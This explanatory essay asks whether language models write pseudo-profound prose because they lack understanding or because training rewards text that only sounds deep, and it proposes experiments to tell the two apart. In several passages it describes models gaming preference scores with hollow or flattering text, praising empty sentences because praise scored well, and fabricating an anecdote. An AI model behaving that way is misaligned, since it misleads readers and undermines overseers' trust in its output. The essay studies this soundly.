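# Pseudo-profound writing by language models: missing understanding or an unrefined training signal?

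## What is pseudo-profound text, and what are the two explanations for it?

Pseudo-profound text is grammatical text that seems deep but has no clear meaning when examined. People have long written it in advertising, politics, and spiritual and academic prose, and psychologists have studied how readers respond to it since 2015. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often write it too, and there is disagreement about why. One explanation is that the models don't understand what they write about, so they can only produce text that sounds deep. The other is that they could do better, but their training has rewarded text that seems deep as much as text that is.

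In August 2025, Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, drew attention to a pseudo-profound line by GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, about politely counting "the German language's teeth". The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) covers his later experiments on how GPT models rate such prose. Languages have no teeth, so a reader has to guess what the line means. The teeth could be hard consonants, and counting them could mean listening for them. Counting them could also mean judging how badly German might bite. Or, since buyers used to look into a horse's mouth to learn its age, the point could be that German is old. None of these readings explains "politely", and nothing in the phrase favours one over the others, so whichever meaning a reader settles on comes from the reader.

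### How readers respond to empty sentences

Pseudo-profound text implies a meaning that it does not adequately contain. The term comes from psychology. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) wanted sentences they could be confident meant nothing, so they took ten from two websites that generate sentences automatically. One site randomly inserts words from the tweets of Deepak Chopra, a bestselling author on spirituality and healing, into a grammatical frame. The other does the same with a list of profound-sounding words compiled by its author, Seb Pearce. A typical result is "Imagination is inside exponential space time events." The sentences need correct grammar to imply a meaning. "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty" seems meant to communicate something, but the same words are plain nonsense when reordered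 as "Unparalleled transforms meaning beauty hidden abstract."

In the first of four studies, 279 undergraduates at the University of Waterloo rated the ten sentences on a scale from 1 ("not at all profound") through 2 ("somewhat profound") and 3 ("fairly profound") to 5 ("very profound"). The mean rating was 2.6. Only 18.3% of the students gave an average rating below 2, and 27.2% gave an average above 3. Thomas (2026), in a student research post on language models, repeats the claim that over 80% of participants found the sentences at least somewhat profound. That claim comes from the 18.3% figure, so strictly it describes each student's average over the ten sentences.

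The set-up probably pushed the ratings upwards. The researchers told the students they were interested in "how people experience the profound" and asked them to think about what each sentence might mean. They didn't warn the students that a sentence might mean nothing, and four of the five points on the scale express some degree of profundity. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that people may assume a statement in a psychology study has a meaning. The result is good evidence that readers credit empty sentences with depth when they have no particular reason for suspicion, but weaker evidence of what the same readers would say if someone pressed them.

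On average, readers rate meaningful quotations as more profound than generated sentences. In the third study, 114 American adults rated the generated sentences together with vague tweets by Chopra, well-known motivational quotations ("A wet person does not fear the rain") and plain truths ("Newborn babies require constant attention"). The quotations averaged 3.05, the generated sentences and tweets 2.72, and the plain truths 1.44. A fourth study, which left out the tweets and the plain truths, found a wider gap, with 3.13 for the quotations and 2.29 for the generated sentences. But in the third study the generated sentences scored much closer to the quotations than to the plain truths, even though the plain truths have an obvious meaning. Having content is therefore only part of what makes readers call a sentence profound.

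In the first study, people who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of word problems that each invite a wrong intuitive answer, rated the empty sentences as less profound (r = −.33). The correlation with vocabulary was slightly stronger (r = −.37). *Do people with higher IQ rate pseudo-profound made-up statements as less profound* (Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta, 2024) found a similar correlation with IQ (r = −.28) among 672 people. Reflective readers might be detecting emptiness, or they might just give lower ratings in general. Pennycook and colleagues quote the anthropologist Dan Sperber on the failure to detect emptiness; he says readers often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". To separate the two explanations, they subtracted each person's rating of the empty sentences from the same person's rating of the quotations. The difference correlated with better reasoning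 in the third study (r = .23), but in the full sample of the fourth the correlation was only .10 and not statistically significant, so the evidence for a distinct skill of detection is modest.

In the second study, Chopra's own tweets scored 2.77 and the generated sentences 2.46, and people who rated one set highly tended to rate the other highly too (r = .88). Pennycook and colleagues had picked tweets that seemed vague, so the comparison can't be used to judge Chopra's work as a whole. But a program that shuffles words understands nothing, and Chopra is a fluent English speaker who has written more than twenty bestsellers, yet their sentences had nearly the same effect. Pseudo-profound text, including text from a language model, is therefore poor evidence about what, if anything, its source understands.

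### Bullshit, falsehood and difficult writing

Pennycook and colleagues took the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that aims to impress and shows no direct concern for the truth. A liar has to think he knows the truth, since he means to lead others away from it, but a bullshitter need not know or care what is true. Frankfurt's concept is about the speaker's attitude, while pseudo-profound text is a kind of text, so either can occur without the other. A salesman who invents a precise figure is bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense, although the figure is clear and may by luck be right. A sincere mystic can care a great deal about the truth and still write a sentence with no content. This distinction is useful for studying language models because a patient reader can usually tell whether a program's sentence has any content, without having to answer the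 hard question of whether the program's inner workings make it indifferent to the truth.

A hollow sentence is also different from a false one. "The heart produces all mental activity" is false because it makes a definite claim that physiology contradicts. A hollow sentence doesn't claim anything definite enough to be false.

Difficult writing is the easiest of these to confuse with pseudo-profound text, and the main way to tell them apart is to try paraphrasing. The Templeton Foundation has published a set of recipes for fake profundity, one of which is to speak of "negative or positive attitudinal orientations" where others would say that people are sad or happy. The jargon is inflated, but a reader can put it in plain words and still find a meaning, even if it is banal. In a more extreme case, *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language* (Lupyan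 and Yang, 2026) replaced the content words of ordinary texts with invented strings. One passage begins "At the ghybe of the swuint", which stands for "At the start of the story". Language models could turn such passages back into conventional English that was in many cases close to the original. A pseudo-profound sentence has no such content to recover, even though all its words are familiar.

Emptiness is not always a fault. The philosopher G. A. Cohen wrote about what others call "deep bullshit", text whose obscurity nobody can clear up, and he proposed a quick check for it: add or remove a "not" and see whether the sentence becomes any less plausible. ("Hidden meaning does not transform unparalleled abstract beauty" sounds about as good without the "not".) *Meaning in Gibberish* argues that the kōans of Chan Buddhism, the riddling sayings that teachers put to their students, fit all the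 modern definitions of deep bullshit, that the teachers intended this, and that the practice was neither bad nor unphilosophical. The critic William Empson described something comparable in poetry, passages so empty that readers have to make up a statement of their own. GPT-5's line about teeth came from a piece of fiction, and an admirer could defend it on these grounds. But anyone who makes this defence has to credit the reader with whatever meaning emerges, and show that the emptiness serves some purpose in the teaching or the poem.

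### What people mean by depth

By definition, pseudo-profound text must also seem deep, and philosophers disagree about what depth is. William Hazlitt thought in 1826 that it means tracing many particular effects to one general principle. Bence Nanay argued in 2021 that a profound work resists any straightforward interpretation while encouraging us to keep trying to interpret it. By that standard, empty sentences might count as profound.

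In *Delving into depth*, Cova, Schöpfer and Bezat (2024) asked ordinary speakers two rounds of open questions to compile a list of features that people associate with depth. In a third study, they showed 286 US residents twelve such features and asked which ones something needs to be "deep" or, for about half of the participants, "profound".

| Feature | Necessary for "deep" | Necessary for "profound" |
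|---|---|---|
| Has a meaning, a message to convey | 84.9% | 82.3% |
| Pushes people to think and reflect | 82.7% | 82.3% |
| Is rich and complex, with a lot to unpack | 77.0% | 56.5% |
| Gives new insight into its subject | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Bears on important matters of human life | 64.0% | 53.1% |
| Has a strong emotional impact | 61.2% | 63.3% |
| Is difficult to understand | 40.3% | 19.0% |
| Explains many phenomena in a unified way | 27.3% | 24.5% |

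Hazlitt's unifying principle and difficulty have the two lowest figures in both columns. The second study also found no significant correlation between how deep or profound people rated something they remembered and how hard it had been to understand. Cova and colleagues conclude that the ordinary concept of profundity has five main components: a profound thing has a meaning, which stimulates thought, which leads to a better understanding of something important, and it has an emotional effect. They note that their participants all lived in one country and answered in English. They also note that people asked to explain a concept may mention things that only tend to go with it, as they might say that games are fun when asked what a game is.

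Of these components, a message and an insight are part of what a text conveys, while being made to think and being moved are effects on the reader. An empty sentence can produce both effects, and because they are real, even a careful reader who judges depth by them can be misled. A narrower definition is therefore more useful for judging whether a model's writing has substance: a statement has depth when it conveys a substantive insight that survives paraphrase and questioning.

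The proverb about rain passes this test, if modestly. It means that someone who has already suffered a harm is no longer deterred by the threat of it. It follows that threats should lose their force against people who have little left to lose. Because the proverb makes a claim, there can also be reasons to doubt it. For example, people who have been through something terrible often dread it more than others do.

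### How developers make a language model

The two explanations for hollow writing attribute it to different stages of a model's training. In the first stage, developers produce a base model by training a network on a very large body of text to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. After each prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody grades the text for insight at this stage. The base model learns to continue a physics textbook in the style of physics textbooks and a horoscope in the style of horoscopes.

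A base model makes a poor assistant because it may follow a question with more questions instead of answering it. Developers therefore put it through post-training. They usually start by training it to imitate example answers written by people or other models. The next stage is preference training, in which raters choose the better of two answers to the same request. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, to predict, as a score, how well raters would like an answer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparison without a separate reward model, adjusting the language model to make preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones.

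Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers often use an AI judge instead, which is a language model instructed to grade answers or choose between them. They use AI judges in training and also in testing, for instance to rank models by the quality of their prose. An automatic check can often determine whether an answer in mathematics or programming is right, but no comparable check exists for whether an essay on grief contains an insight, so the essay's score depends on a person's impression or a model's prediction of that impression.

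### The two explanations

According to the missing-understanding explanation, models write hollow text because they do not grasp meaning well enough to write anything deeper. This explanation has to account for a difference in the text, so it needs a practical sense of understanding. Understanding a claim in this sense means being able to paraphrase it, draw its consequences and say what would count against it. Each of these abilities can be tested, as the work of Lupyan and Yang illustrates for paraphrase, and a model may have one without the others, or have all three for some subjects only. In another sense, understanding requires conscious experience or a connection to the world like a person's, and no amount of good prose would settle whether a model has that.

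Put this way, the explanation can be tested. Suppose a model that writes hollow text about grief can restate claims about grief, say what follows from them and name the evidence against them. Suppose it can then write something deep about grief after a change in what its training rewarded, with no new knowledge of the subject. Together, these results would be strong evidence against the explanation. The first result alone would not be enough, because many people can follow Darwin's argument but could never have thought of it, and a defender can always say that the model doesn't understand *well enough*. Defenders would have to say beforehand how much understanding deep writing takes, or the explanation would become unfalsifiable.

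According to the training-signal explanation, models write hollow text because the scores used in training do not distinguish deep text from text that only sounds deep. The explanation assumes that raters, reward models or AI judges score hollow text about as highly as deep text, or higher. It also assumes that the model can write better than it usually does, since otherwise more accurate scores would not improve its writing. The explanation would be wrong if the scores turned out to favour deep text reliably, or if developers corrected the scores and the writing stayed as hollow as before.

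If a base model wrote the same kind of hollow text as often as a preference-trained model does, preference training is unlikely to have introduced it, though it might have failed to remove it. The base model could have learned to write this way from human text, which contains hollow passages too.

Both explanations could be partly true, for different models or different subjects. The request may also be part of the cause. Someone who asks for "something profound about time" hasn't given the writer anything in particular to say, and a competent human author might also respond with something that sounds good but means little.

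Writing hollow text is also a different failing from not recognising it. Pennycook and colleagues made a similar distinction, noting that philosophers had mostly studied the people who produce bullshit, while their own interest was in the people who receive it. Research on models has often begun with reception, too. *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023) tested whether GPT-4 and other models can identify language meant to impress. Arena tested in 2026 how often models push back on nonsense, and found rates from 2% for GPT-4o-mini to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Neither test measures whether a model can write a deep sentence.

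If a model reliably recognises hollow text but still writes it, the missing-understanding explanation is harder to defend. It isn't ruled out, because, as with the reader of Darwin, the ability to judge writing may not bring the ability to produce it. If a model praises an empty sentence, it may not have noticed that the sentence is empty, or it may have learned in post-training that praise earns a higher score.

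## What evidence could tell the two explanations apart?

A reader can't tell from a hollow paragraph about grief whether the model could have written a better one. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. Someone can perform well without the underlying ability or badly despite having it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who passes a test by cheating and a well-prepared student who fails one out of anxiety. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a traveller, who may find her way well or badly whether or not she has a map.

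Psychologists who study people try to avoid both crediting someone with an ability because they did well and denying them one because they did badly. But according to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, researchers who study language models almost always watch for only the first mistake. With hollow writing, the risk is mainly the second, because a reader may decide that a model lacks an ability when it has only written badly.

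### An illustration with two writers

A small model shows why the same text fits both explanations. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the quantities in it. Suppose a writer chooses an amount of surface polish, s, and an amount of depth, d, to maximise

a·s + b·d − s²/2 − c·d²/2

Here a is what training pays for each unit of polish and b is what it pays for each unit of depth. The squared terms are costs, and c is how hard depth is for this writer. A little more depth earns b and costs c·d, so the writer stops adding depth when the two are equal, at d = b/c. Polish settles at s = a in the same way. (A language model doesn't weigh costs as it writes. The maximising stands for what training does to it over many small adjustments.)

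Suppose depth is easy but poorly rewarded for one writer (b = 0.1, c = 1), as in the training-signal explanation, and hard but well rewarded for another (b = 1, c = 10), as in the missing-understanding explanation. Both produce a depth of 0.1, and if a is the same for both, so is their polish. However many of their texts we read, we can learn only the ratio b/c, not b or c separately.

If we add 0.9 to b for both writers, the first writer's depth rises to 1.0, while the second's rises only to 0.19. Dividing the change in b by the change in depth gives c, which is 0.9/0.9 = 1 for the first writer and 0.9/0.09 = 10 for the second. So an experiment that changes what training rewards can reveal a difference in c that reading the writers' work can't.

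This is harder in practice for two reasons. First, nobody knows how much a new training signal raises b, so an experimenter needs a comparison. One option is to train the same model in the same way for a quality it can certainly produce, such as shorter sentences, and measure how much its writing changes. Second, the illustration keeps c fixed, but real training might make depth easier for the model. If raising b to 1.9 also lowered the second writer's c from 10 to 1.9, that writer would also reach a depth of 1.0, and the two would again be indistinguishable.

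### Ability and tendency

Researchers who evaluate AI systems have begun to measure abilities and tendencies separately. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. More ability normally helps, but a tendency can be too weak or too strong for a task. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) therefore models success as likely only when the tendency falls within a certain range. In one example, a system that prefers red objects to blue ones has to choose the pot with more money. Even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice if the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, but a much stronger preference does no harm if the blue pot holds $200.

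Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote questions that were easy apart from the tendency being tested, so that ability wouldn't affect the result. They then tested whether tendencies help to predict which questions a model will get right. One of the tendencies was "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of making claims about things one doesn't know. Adding tendencies to 18 abilities raised the predictor's accuracy on benchmarks it had not seen by 0.019, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect (p = 0.0068, twelve models). There was no significant gain on the kinds of benchmark it had seen. The improvement is small, but it suggests that a model's failures don't all come from a lack of ability.

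The 28 propensities in the battery by Romero and colleagues don't include a preference for sounding deep, but a test for one could also use easy tasks. An experimenter could supply the insight by giving the model notes that contain a worked-out claim about grief, check that it can paraphrase the claim, and ask for a paragraph based on it. If the paragraph still turns the claim into vague phrases, missing understanding is an unlikely cause. If the model writes a clear paragraph with the notes but an empty one without them, it either couldn't find an insight by itself or hadn't learned to look for one.

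### Four tests

One test is to show a model two sentences in the same style, one deep and one that only sounds deep, and ask it to pick the deep one. If the model lacks understanding, it should do little better than guessing. If the problem is an unrefined training signal, it should do clearly better, because a model that could write something deep should usually be able to tell it from an imitation.

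The test has to give the model a fair chance to show what it can do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people in such comparisons may get instructions and practice trials while models get neither, and that a base model can fail a test just because it doesn't answer in the required format. The probabilities it gives to the possible answers may still show the ability. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) similarly proposes treating the probabilities as competence and the prompted answer as performance. For a base model, an experimenter could put a few solved pairs in the prompt and compare the probabilities of "first" and "second" as the next word.

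A fair test also shouldn't require models to do better than people can. People often find empty sentences profound too, so a few mistakes don't show that a model lacks understanding.

The training-signal explanation predicts that models will write with much more depth if developers replace the training score with one that favours depth. The missing-understanding explanation predicts only a small gain or a change of style. The result counts only if the new score does favour depth, which someone has to check on texts not used in training.

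**Transfer.** A model might learn to write better aphorisms by copying the features of good ones. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a parallel in ethics, where a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without stable commitments underneath. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. An experimenter can check for imitation by training a model on aphorisms and testing it on condolence letters or film reviews. If the model lacks understanding, most of the gain should stay with aphorisms. If the training signal was the problem, much of the gain should carry over, since the model could already write with depth in the other forms. Finding transfer would be more informative than finding none, because a model with a general ability might still learn to use it only in the form it practised.

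Researchers can compare the numbers a model's network computes when it reads or writes deep and hollow sentences, look for a pattern that differs between the two, and strengthen that pattern while the model writes. If the writing becomes deeper, the network already contained something relevant to depth that it wasn't using, as the training-signal explanation predicts. The missing-understanding explanation predicts that researchers will find no such pattern, or that strengthening it will only add more abstract words.

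*Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) treats competence as behaviour that depends causally on the relevant property and does not vary with others. By that standard, changing the pattern for depth should change the content of the writing, while changing a pattern for another property, such as abstractness, should not. Thomas proposed such an intervention in *Mapping ‘Profundity’ in LLMs* but did not carry it out. A negative result would be weak evidence, since a pattern that helps a model judge sentences may not help it write them.

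### What the combined results would mean

Recognition and improvement are most informative together.

| | The writing becomes deeper when the signal changes | The writing stays hollow |
|---|---|---|
| **The model recognises depth** | Best case for the training-signal explanation, especially if the gain transfers | The model can judge but not write, or the new training was too weak or rewarded the wrong thing |
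| **The model does not recognise depth** | The training taught something new, or the recognition test missed an ability | Best case for the missing-understanding explanation, if both tests were fair |

If a model could recognise a deep sentence but a better training signal didn't help it write one, that would be a problem for simple versions of both explanations. Something similar happens with plain facts. *Inside-Out* (2025) found that three language models ranked possible answers better internally than by any outward measure, by a relative gap of 40% on average. For 9% of the questions, the internal ranking put the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts. If facts can be this hard to get out of a model, insights might be too, so a model's ability to recognise depth would not by itself show that the training signal is to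 blame.

The opposite combination, in which a model fails the recognition test but writes better after retraining, should make an experimenter suspicious. The model may have learned a style that readers mistake for depth. The recognition test may also have been badly designed, in which case measuring the model's probabilities or rewording the test should reveal the ability. Repeating the test after retraining would also help. If recognition improved along with the writing, the training probably taught the model something new.

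If tests find no sign that a model recognizes pseudo-profound writing, and training doesn't reduce it, that supports the missing-understanding explanation, but only if the methods work. To check the methods, researchers can test whether the same recognition procedure detects something the model is known to be able to judge, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and whether the same training procedure can change something simple, such as sentence length.

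### Revealing an ability or teaching one

If a model writes more deeply after retraining, the retraining may have brought out an ability it already had, which researchers call elicitation, or taught it a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) that a model's behaviour before training may not be enough to show whether an ability is latent or absent, and that performance can improve with more data in either case.

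Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, show how large an improvement can be without anything new. Many post-training methods raise a model's reward, R, but penalise it for moving away from the base model, with a number β setting the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, for two possible answers x and y,

log(new odds of x over y) = log(old odds of x over y) + (R(x) − R(y))/β

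Suppose a base model gives one deep answer for every 1,000 hollow ones. For simplicity, suppose also that scores don't vary among deep answers or among hollow ones. The logarithm of 1/1,000 is −6.9. With β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 1 for the deep answers adds 1/0.1 = 10 to this, giving 3.1, or odds of about 22 to 1 in favour of depth. The writing would seem transformed, although the base model could already have produced every deep answer. If deep and hollow answers get the same reward, nothing is added, so the odds stay at 1 to 1,000 and the trained model would be about as hollow as the base model.

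The obvious check is therefore to sample the base model many times before any retraining. Li and Liu distinguish answers that are only rare from answers that ordinary sampling can't reliably reach because they need a series of improbable steps. If one answer in 1,000 is deep, a sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. But people who read 3,000 hollow answers will probably find some that seem deep. The readers should therefore also see sentences from a random generator, without being told which are which, and the model's answers should pass as deep more often than the generator's.

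If the base model does produce some deep answers, researchers can retrain it on those alone. Li and Liu note that the same training method can reveal an ability the model already had or give it a new one, depending on where the examples come from. Examples by a skilled author or a stronger model may contain insights that the model could not have reached itself. Using only the model's own best answers avoids this problem, although the people who select them still add information about which answers are good.

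Keeping the training set small is another safeguard. Donoway and colleagues explain why even one example can elicit an ability. If a learner is choosing among m possible rules and an example fits only one of them, the uncertainty drops from log m to zero. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might answer "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example shows which kind of answer is wanted. Similarly, a request for "something profound" could call for a greeting-card line or for a claim the writer is prepared to defend. A few examples could show which is wanted, but they could hardly teach a model to have insights about every subject.

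Experiments on other tasks support this reasoning. *Bits That Count* found that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and that a single example was often enough to elicit a large part of a model's best performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, adjusting only 10 to 100 randomly chosen numbers inside a network closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully retrained one. An earlier study of small controlled tasks, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), found that further training changed existing abilities very little and that an ability that seemed lost could be revived.

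*Bits That Count* uses a measure that adds up how much worse a model predicts each new training answer than the finished model predicts answers it hasn't seen. The paper's tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Because the measure needs answers to predict, it would suit a choice between a deep and a hollow sentence better than an open request for an essay. Donoway and colleagues warn that it measures better prediction, which may or may not come from understanding.

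Improvement after training on a small set of examples can also mislead. A model can learn to avoid abstract nouns from a few examples, and may then appear deeper without having more to say. Improvement on unrelated topics is better evidence. If a few dozen answers about grief lead a model to write something insightful about taxation, the examples can't have supplied the insight, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. A defender of the missing-understanding explanation could reply that the examples taught a general skill, such as checking whether a sentence makes a claim. That may be true, but then the missing skill was a small one, and the model already had the rest of what deep writing takes. If a small training set changes nothing, that is weaker evidence that the ability is missing, because a larger set might still bring it out.

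### A usable experiment

The recognition test requires pairs of sentences that differ in depth and as little else as possible. In the data Thomas used, the profound sentences were quotations from well-known authors, while the hollow ones came from a template. The words in the quotations were on average about five times as common as those in the hollow sentences. A model could tell such sentences apart by vocabulary or rhythm, or because the quotations were in its training data. The same people should therefore write both sentences in each pair, use similar words in both, and keep them unpublished.

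In one invented pair, the deep sentence is "A promise matters most on the day we no longer want to keep it", and the pseudo-profound one is "A day matters most in the promise we no longer want to keep." Before the test, independent readers should try to paraphrase every sentence without knowing which kind it is. A pair stays in the test only if they largely agree on what the deep sentence means and can't agree on what the other means.

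The model then sees each pair in both orders and chooses the deeper sentence each time, so a habit of picking the first one gives no advantage. Choosing also avoids a problem with separate ratings, such as the five-point scale used in *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*. On that scale, a model may rate an empty sentence highly simply because it rates everything highly.

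Next, the model gets each sentence separately and has to provide a paraphrase, a consequence and a counterexample. For the first sentence about promises, a good paraphrase is that promises exist to bind us after our wishes change. One consequence is that a promise to do what one would have done anyway adds little. A counterexample is a parent's promise to come home, which reassures a frightened child even if the parent never wavers. The model may also answer that a sentence makes no clear claim, so that it doesn't have to invent a meaning for the hollow sentences. Repeating the task in fresh conversations gives a further check, because invented meanings should vary more than real ones.

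The last check compares each sentence with its opposite. It is a version of the "not" test, which Cohen, in *Deeper into Bullshit*, credits to Arthur J. Brown. Changing "most" to "least" in "A promise matters most on the day we no longer want to keep it" contradicts something the reader has understood. The same change to "A day matters most in the promise we no longer want to keep" produces a sentence that sounds about as deep as the original.

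Cohen's check can flag a clear sentence as unclear. "The number of stars in the galaxy is even" is clear, but its negation is just as plausible. Cohen doesn't claim that the check catches every unclear text, but does claim that it is enough to show that a text is unclear, which is too strong. The check is still useful for comparing the deep and hollow sentences in a pair. If a model rates the deep sentences differently from their opposites, but doesn't do so for the hollow ones, it is responding to what the sentences claim.

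The test needs enough pairs to distinguish the model's score from guessing. If a model gets 60% of 200 pairs right, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or about 3.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 53% to 67%, which excludes the 50% expected from guessing. With only 50 pairs, the interval would run from 46% to 74%, so the model could still be guessing. Asking about ten pairs twenty times each is no substitute for 200 different pairs, because the result might depend on something peculiar to those ten.

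A score of 60% would still be poor, even if it isn't luck, because a model that could judge only 20% of the pairs correctly and guessed at the rest would average 60%. People should take the same test with the same instructions, since a score of 60% means something different if careful readers get 65% than if they get 95%.

For the writing test, the experimenter could retrain three copies of the model on small, equal-sized sets of answers. The first set contains answers that readers judged deep, the second contains answers chosen only for their plain style, and the third contains answers chosen at random. All three copies then respond to 200 new requests, mostly for kinds of writing that were not in the training. Readers who don't know which copy wrote an answer try to paraphrase it, draw a consequence from it and find a counterexample. If the copy trained on deep answers does no better than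 the copy trained on plain style, training on deep answers probably improved only the style.

Using the same requests before and after training gives a more precise estimate of the improvement. Suppose the share of answers that pass rises from 20% to 28%. With a different set of 200 requests each time, the 95% interval for the gain would run from just below zero to 16 percentage points, so the improvement could be chance. If the same 200 requests are used both times, and 24 answers go from failing to passing while 8 go the other way, the interval narrows to about 3 to 13 points.

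## Does a lack of understanding account for the hollowness?

Bender and Koller (2020) made the best-known argument that language models lack understanding. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), they argued that a system trained only to predict text can't learn what the text means, however much text it is trained on. If they are right, this lack of understanding might seem enough to explain hollow writing.

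### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, on separate desert islands, who send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen either island, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

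The octopus can probably manage small talk. Then A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did to similar messages. A may well be satisfied. Later a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has nothing useful to send. When Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!"

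The argument behind the story depends on their definition of meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents. Formally, meaning is a set of pairs (e, i), where i is an intent that someone can use the expression e to evoke. Understanding means getting from e to i. The intents are about something outside language, as the intent behind "Open the window!" is about a window. A learner that sees only text sees the e in each pair but never the i, so it can't learn which intents go with which expressions, however much text it sees.

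The argument is weakest in assuming that expressions alone carry too little information about intents. People write about rope when they tie, climb and haul, so text about rope contains a good deal about what rope is for. Bender and Koller accept that the octopus learns a reflection of what A and B mean, and that this can be useful, but they deny that it is enough. The disagreement is therefore partly about degree, and a defender of the argument would have to say how much of that reflection deep writing requires.

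One reply is that much of a word's meaning lies in how it is used and what its use implies. Someone who understands "promise" knows that a promise creates an obligation, that the recipient can waive it, and that an accident excuses a broken promise better than a change of mood does. A learner could pick up these connections from text without perceiving anything. Bender and Koller respond that "use" should mean using words in the real world to convey something to real people, not just how words are distributed in a body of text.

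They also cite research finding that Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and that English-learning infants who heard Mandarin from a person learned to distinguish its sounds, while those who heard it from a recording on television didn't. This is evidence about how children learn, but weaker evidence about what any learner could extract from text, since a model trains on far more language than a child hears.

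*Does Writing have a Future?* quotes a division of the objection into two claims. The first is that a language model can't have a world model because it has no direct access to the world. The second is that it doesn't know what "chair" stands for because it has never seen or felt a chair. The reply from inference works better against the first claim. It may not show that a language model knows what "chair" stands for, but that knowledge matters less for writing an essay on promises than for building a catapult.

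The argument also covers less than people often assume. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict text, and they say that their argument doesn't apply when the training data contain something more. For example, they think a model trained only on Java programs could not learn to run one. But they allow that some published code includes tests that pair inputs with correct outputs, and that a learner equipped to interpret these tests would have partial grounding. They also list photographs, and dialogues with a record of whether the exchange succeeded, as promising sources of grounding. Preference training resembles the dialogues, because raters' choices record how readers received an answer, and developers now train many models on images too. The argument therefore applies better to a text-only base model than to the chatbots whose prose prompted the complaint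 about hollowness.

Another reply comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study which found that models represent sentiment linearly, meaning roughly that a single direction in the network's internal numbers runs from negative to positive. It also cites a study which found that pretrained models add numbers using Fourier features, components that repeat at regular intervals, as the last digit does every ten numbers. This method involves more than recalling memorised sums.

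Bender and Koller anticipated this kind of reply. They accept that a network's internal numbers capture some aspects of meaning, such as which words are similar, but say that the numbers lack an interpretation and would not be enough to build the catapult. Whoever is right, an organised method for addition, or success in mathematics, is evidence only against a general lack of understanding, because a model could have such a method for addition and nothing comparable for grief.

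### Indifference to the truth

In "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater apply Frankfurt's idea of bullshit, speech without concern for the truth, to chatbots and distinguish two kinds. A speaker of soft bullshit doesn't care whether it is true, but does not intend to mislead anyone about what he is doing. A speaker of hard bullshit also intends to mislead the audience about his agenda, like a student pretending to have done the reading.

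They argue that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, then it doesn't intend to say anything true. If it does have intentions, its design suggests that it aims to sound like a person, and to be truthful only so far as that helps. They acknowledge that their case for hard bullshit is more controversial. Developers refined ChatGPT in a process rather like artificial selection, which gave it the function of seeming like a normal conversational partner. If this function counts as an intention, ChatGPT misleads its readers about what it is.

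Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, thinks the comparison with human bullshitters is broadly right but objects to the details. Frankfurt's bullshitter is indifferent to the truth of what he says, so he must be able to say something, which on the standard view requires intentions. Wind in the trees can sound like "shhh", and stones on a beach can happen to spell "hi", but neither says anything. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on a publisher's community site, goes further and calls it a category mistake to attribute indifference to something that isn't an agent. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, also rejects the charge of bullshitting, arguing that it has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims.

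Fisher's solution is a definition that doesn't require a mind. On her account, a model bullshits when it responds to a request for facts with a claim it hasn't first assessed for truth. Models can do this, but they don't have to. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond, and it described the fall, the photographers and Major's good-natured smile. When she gave it the same prompt in November, it replied that there was no documented incident of the kind. Fisher doesn't know what changed, but the example suggests that a model's indifference to truth can be reduced without settling whether it has a mind.

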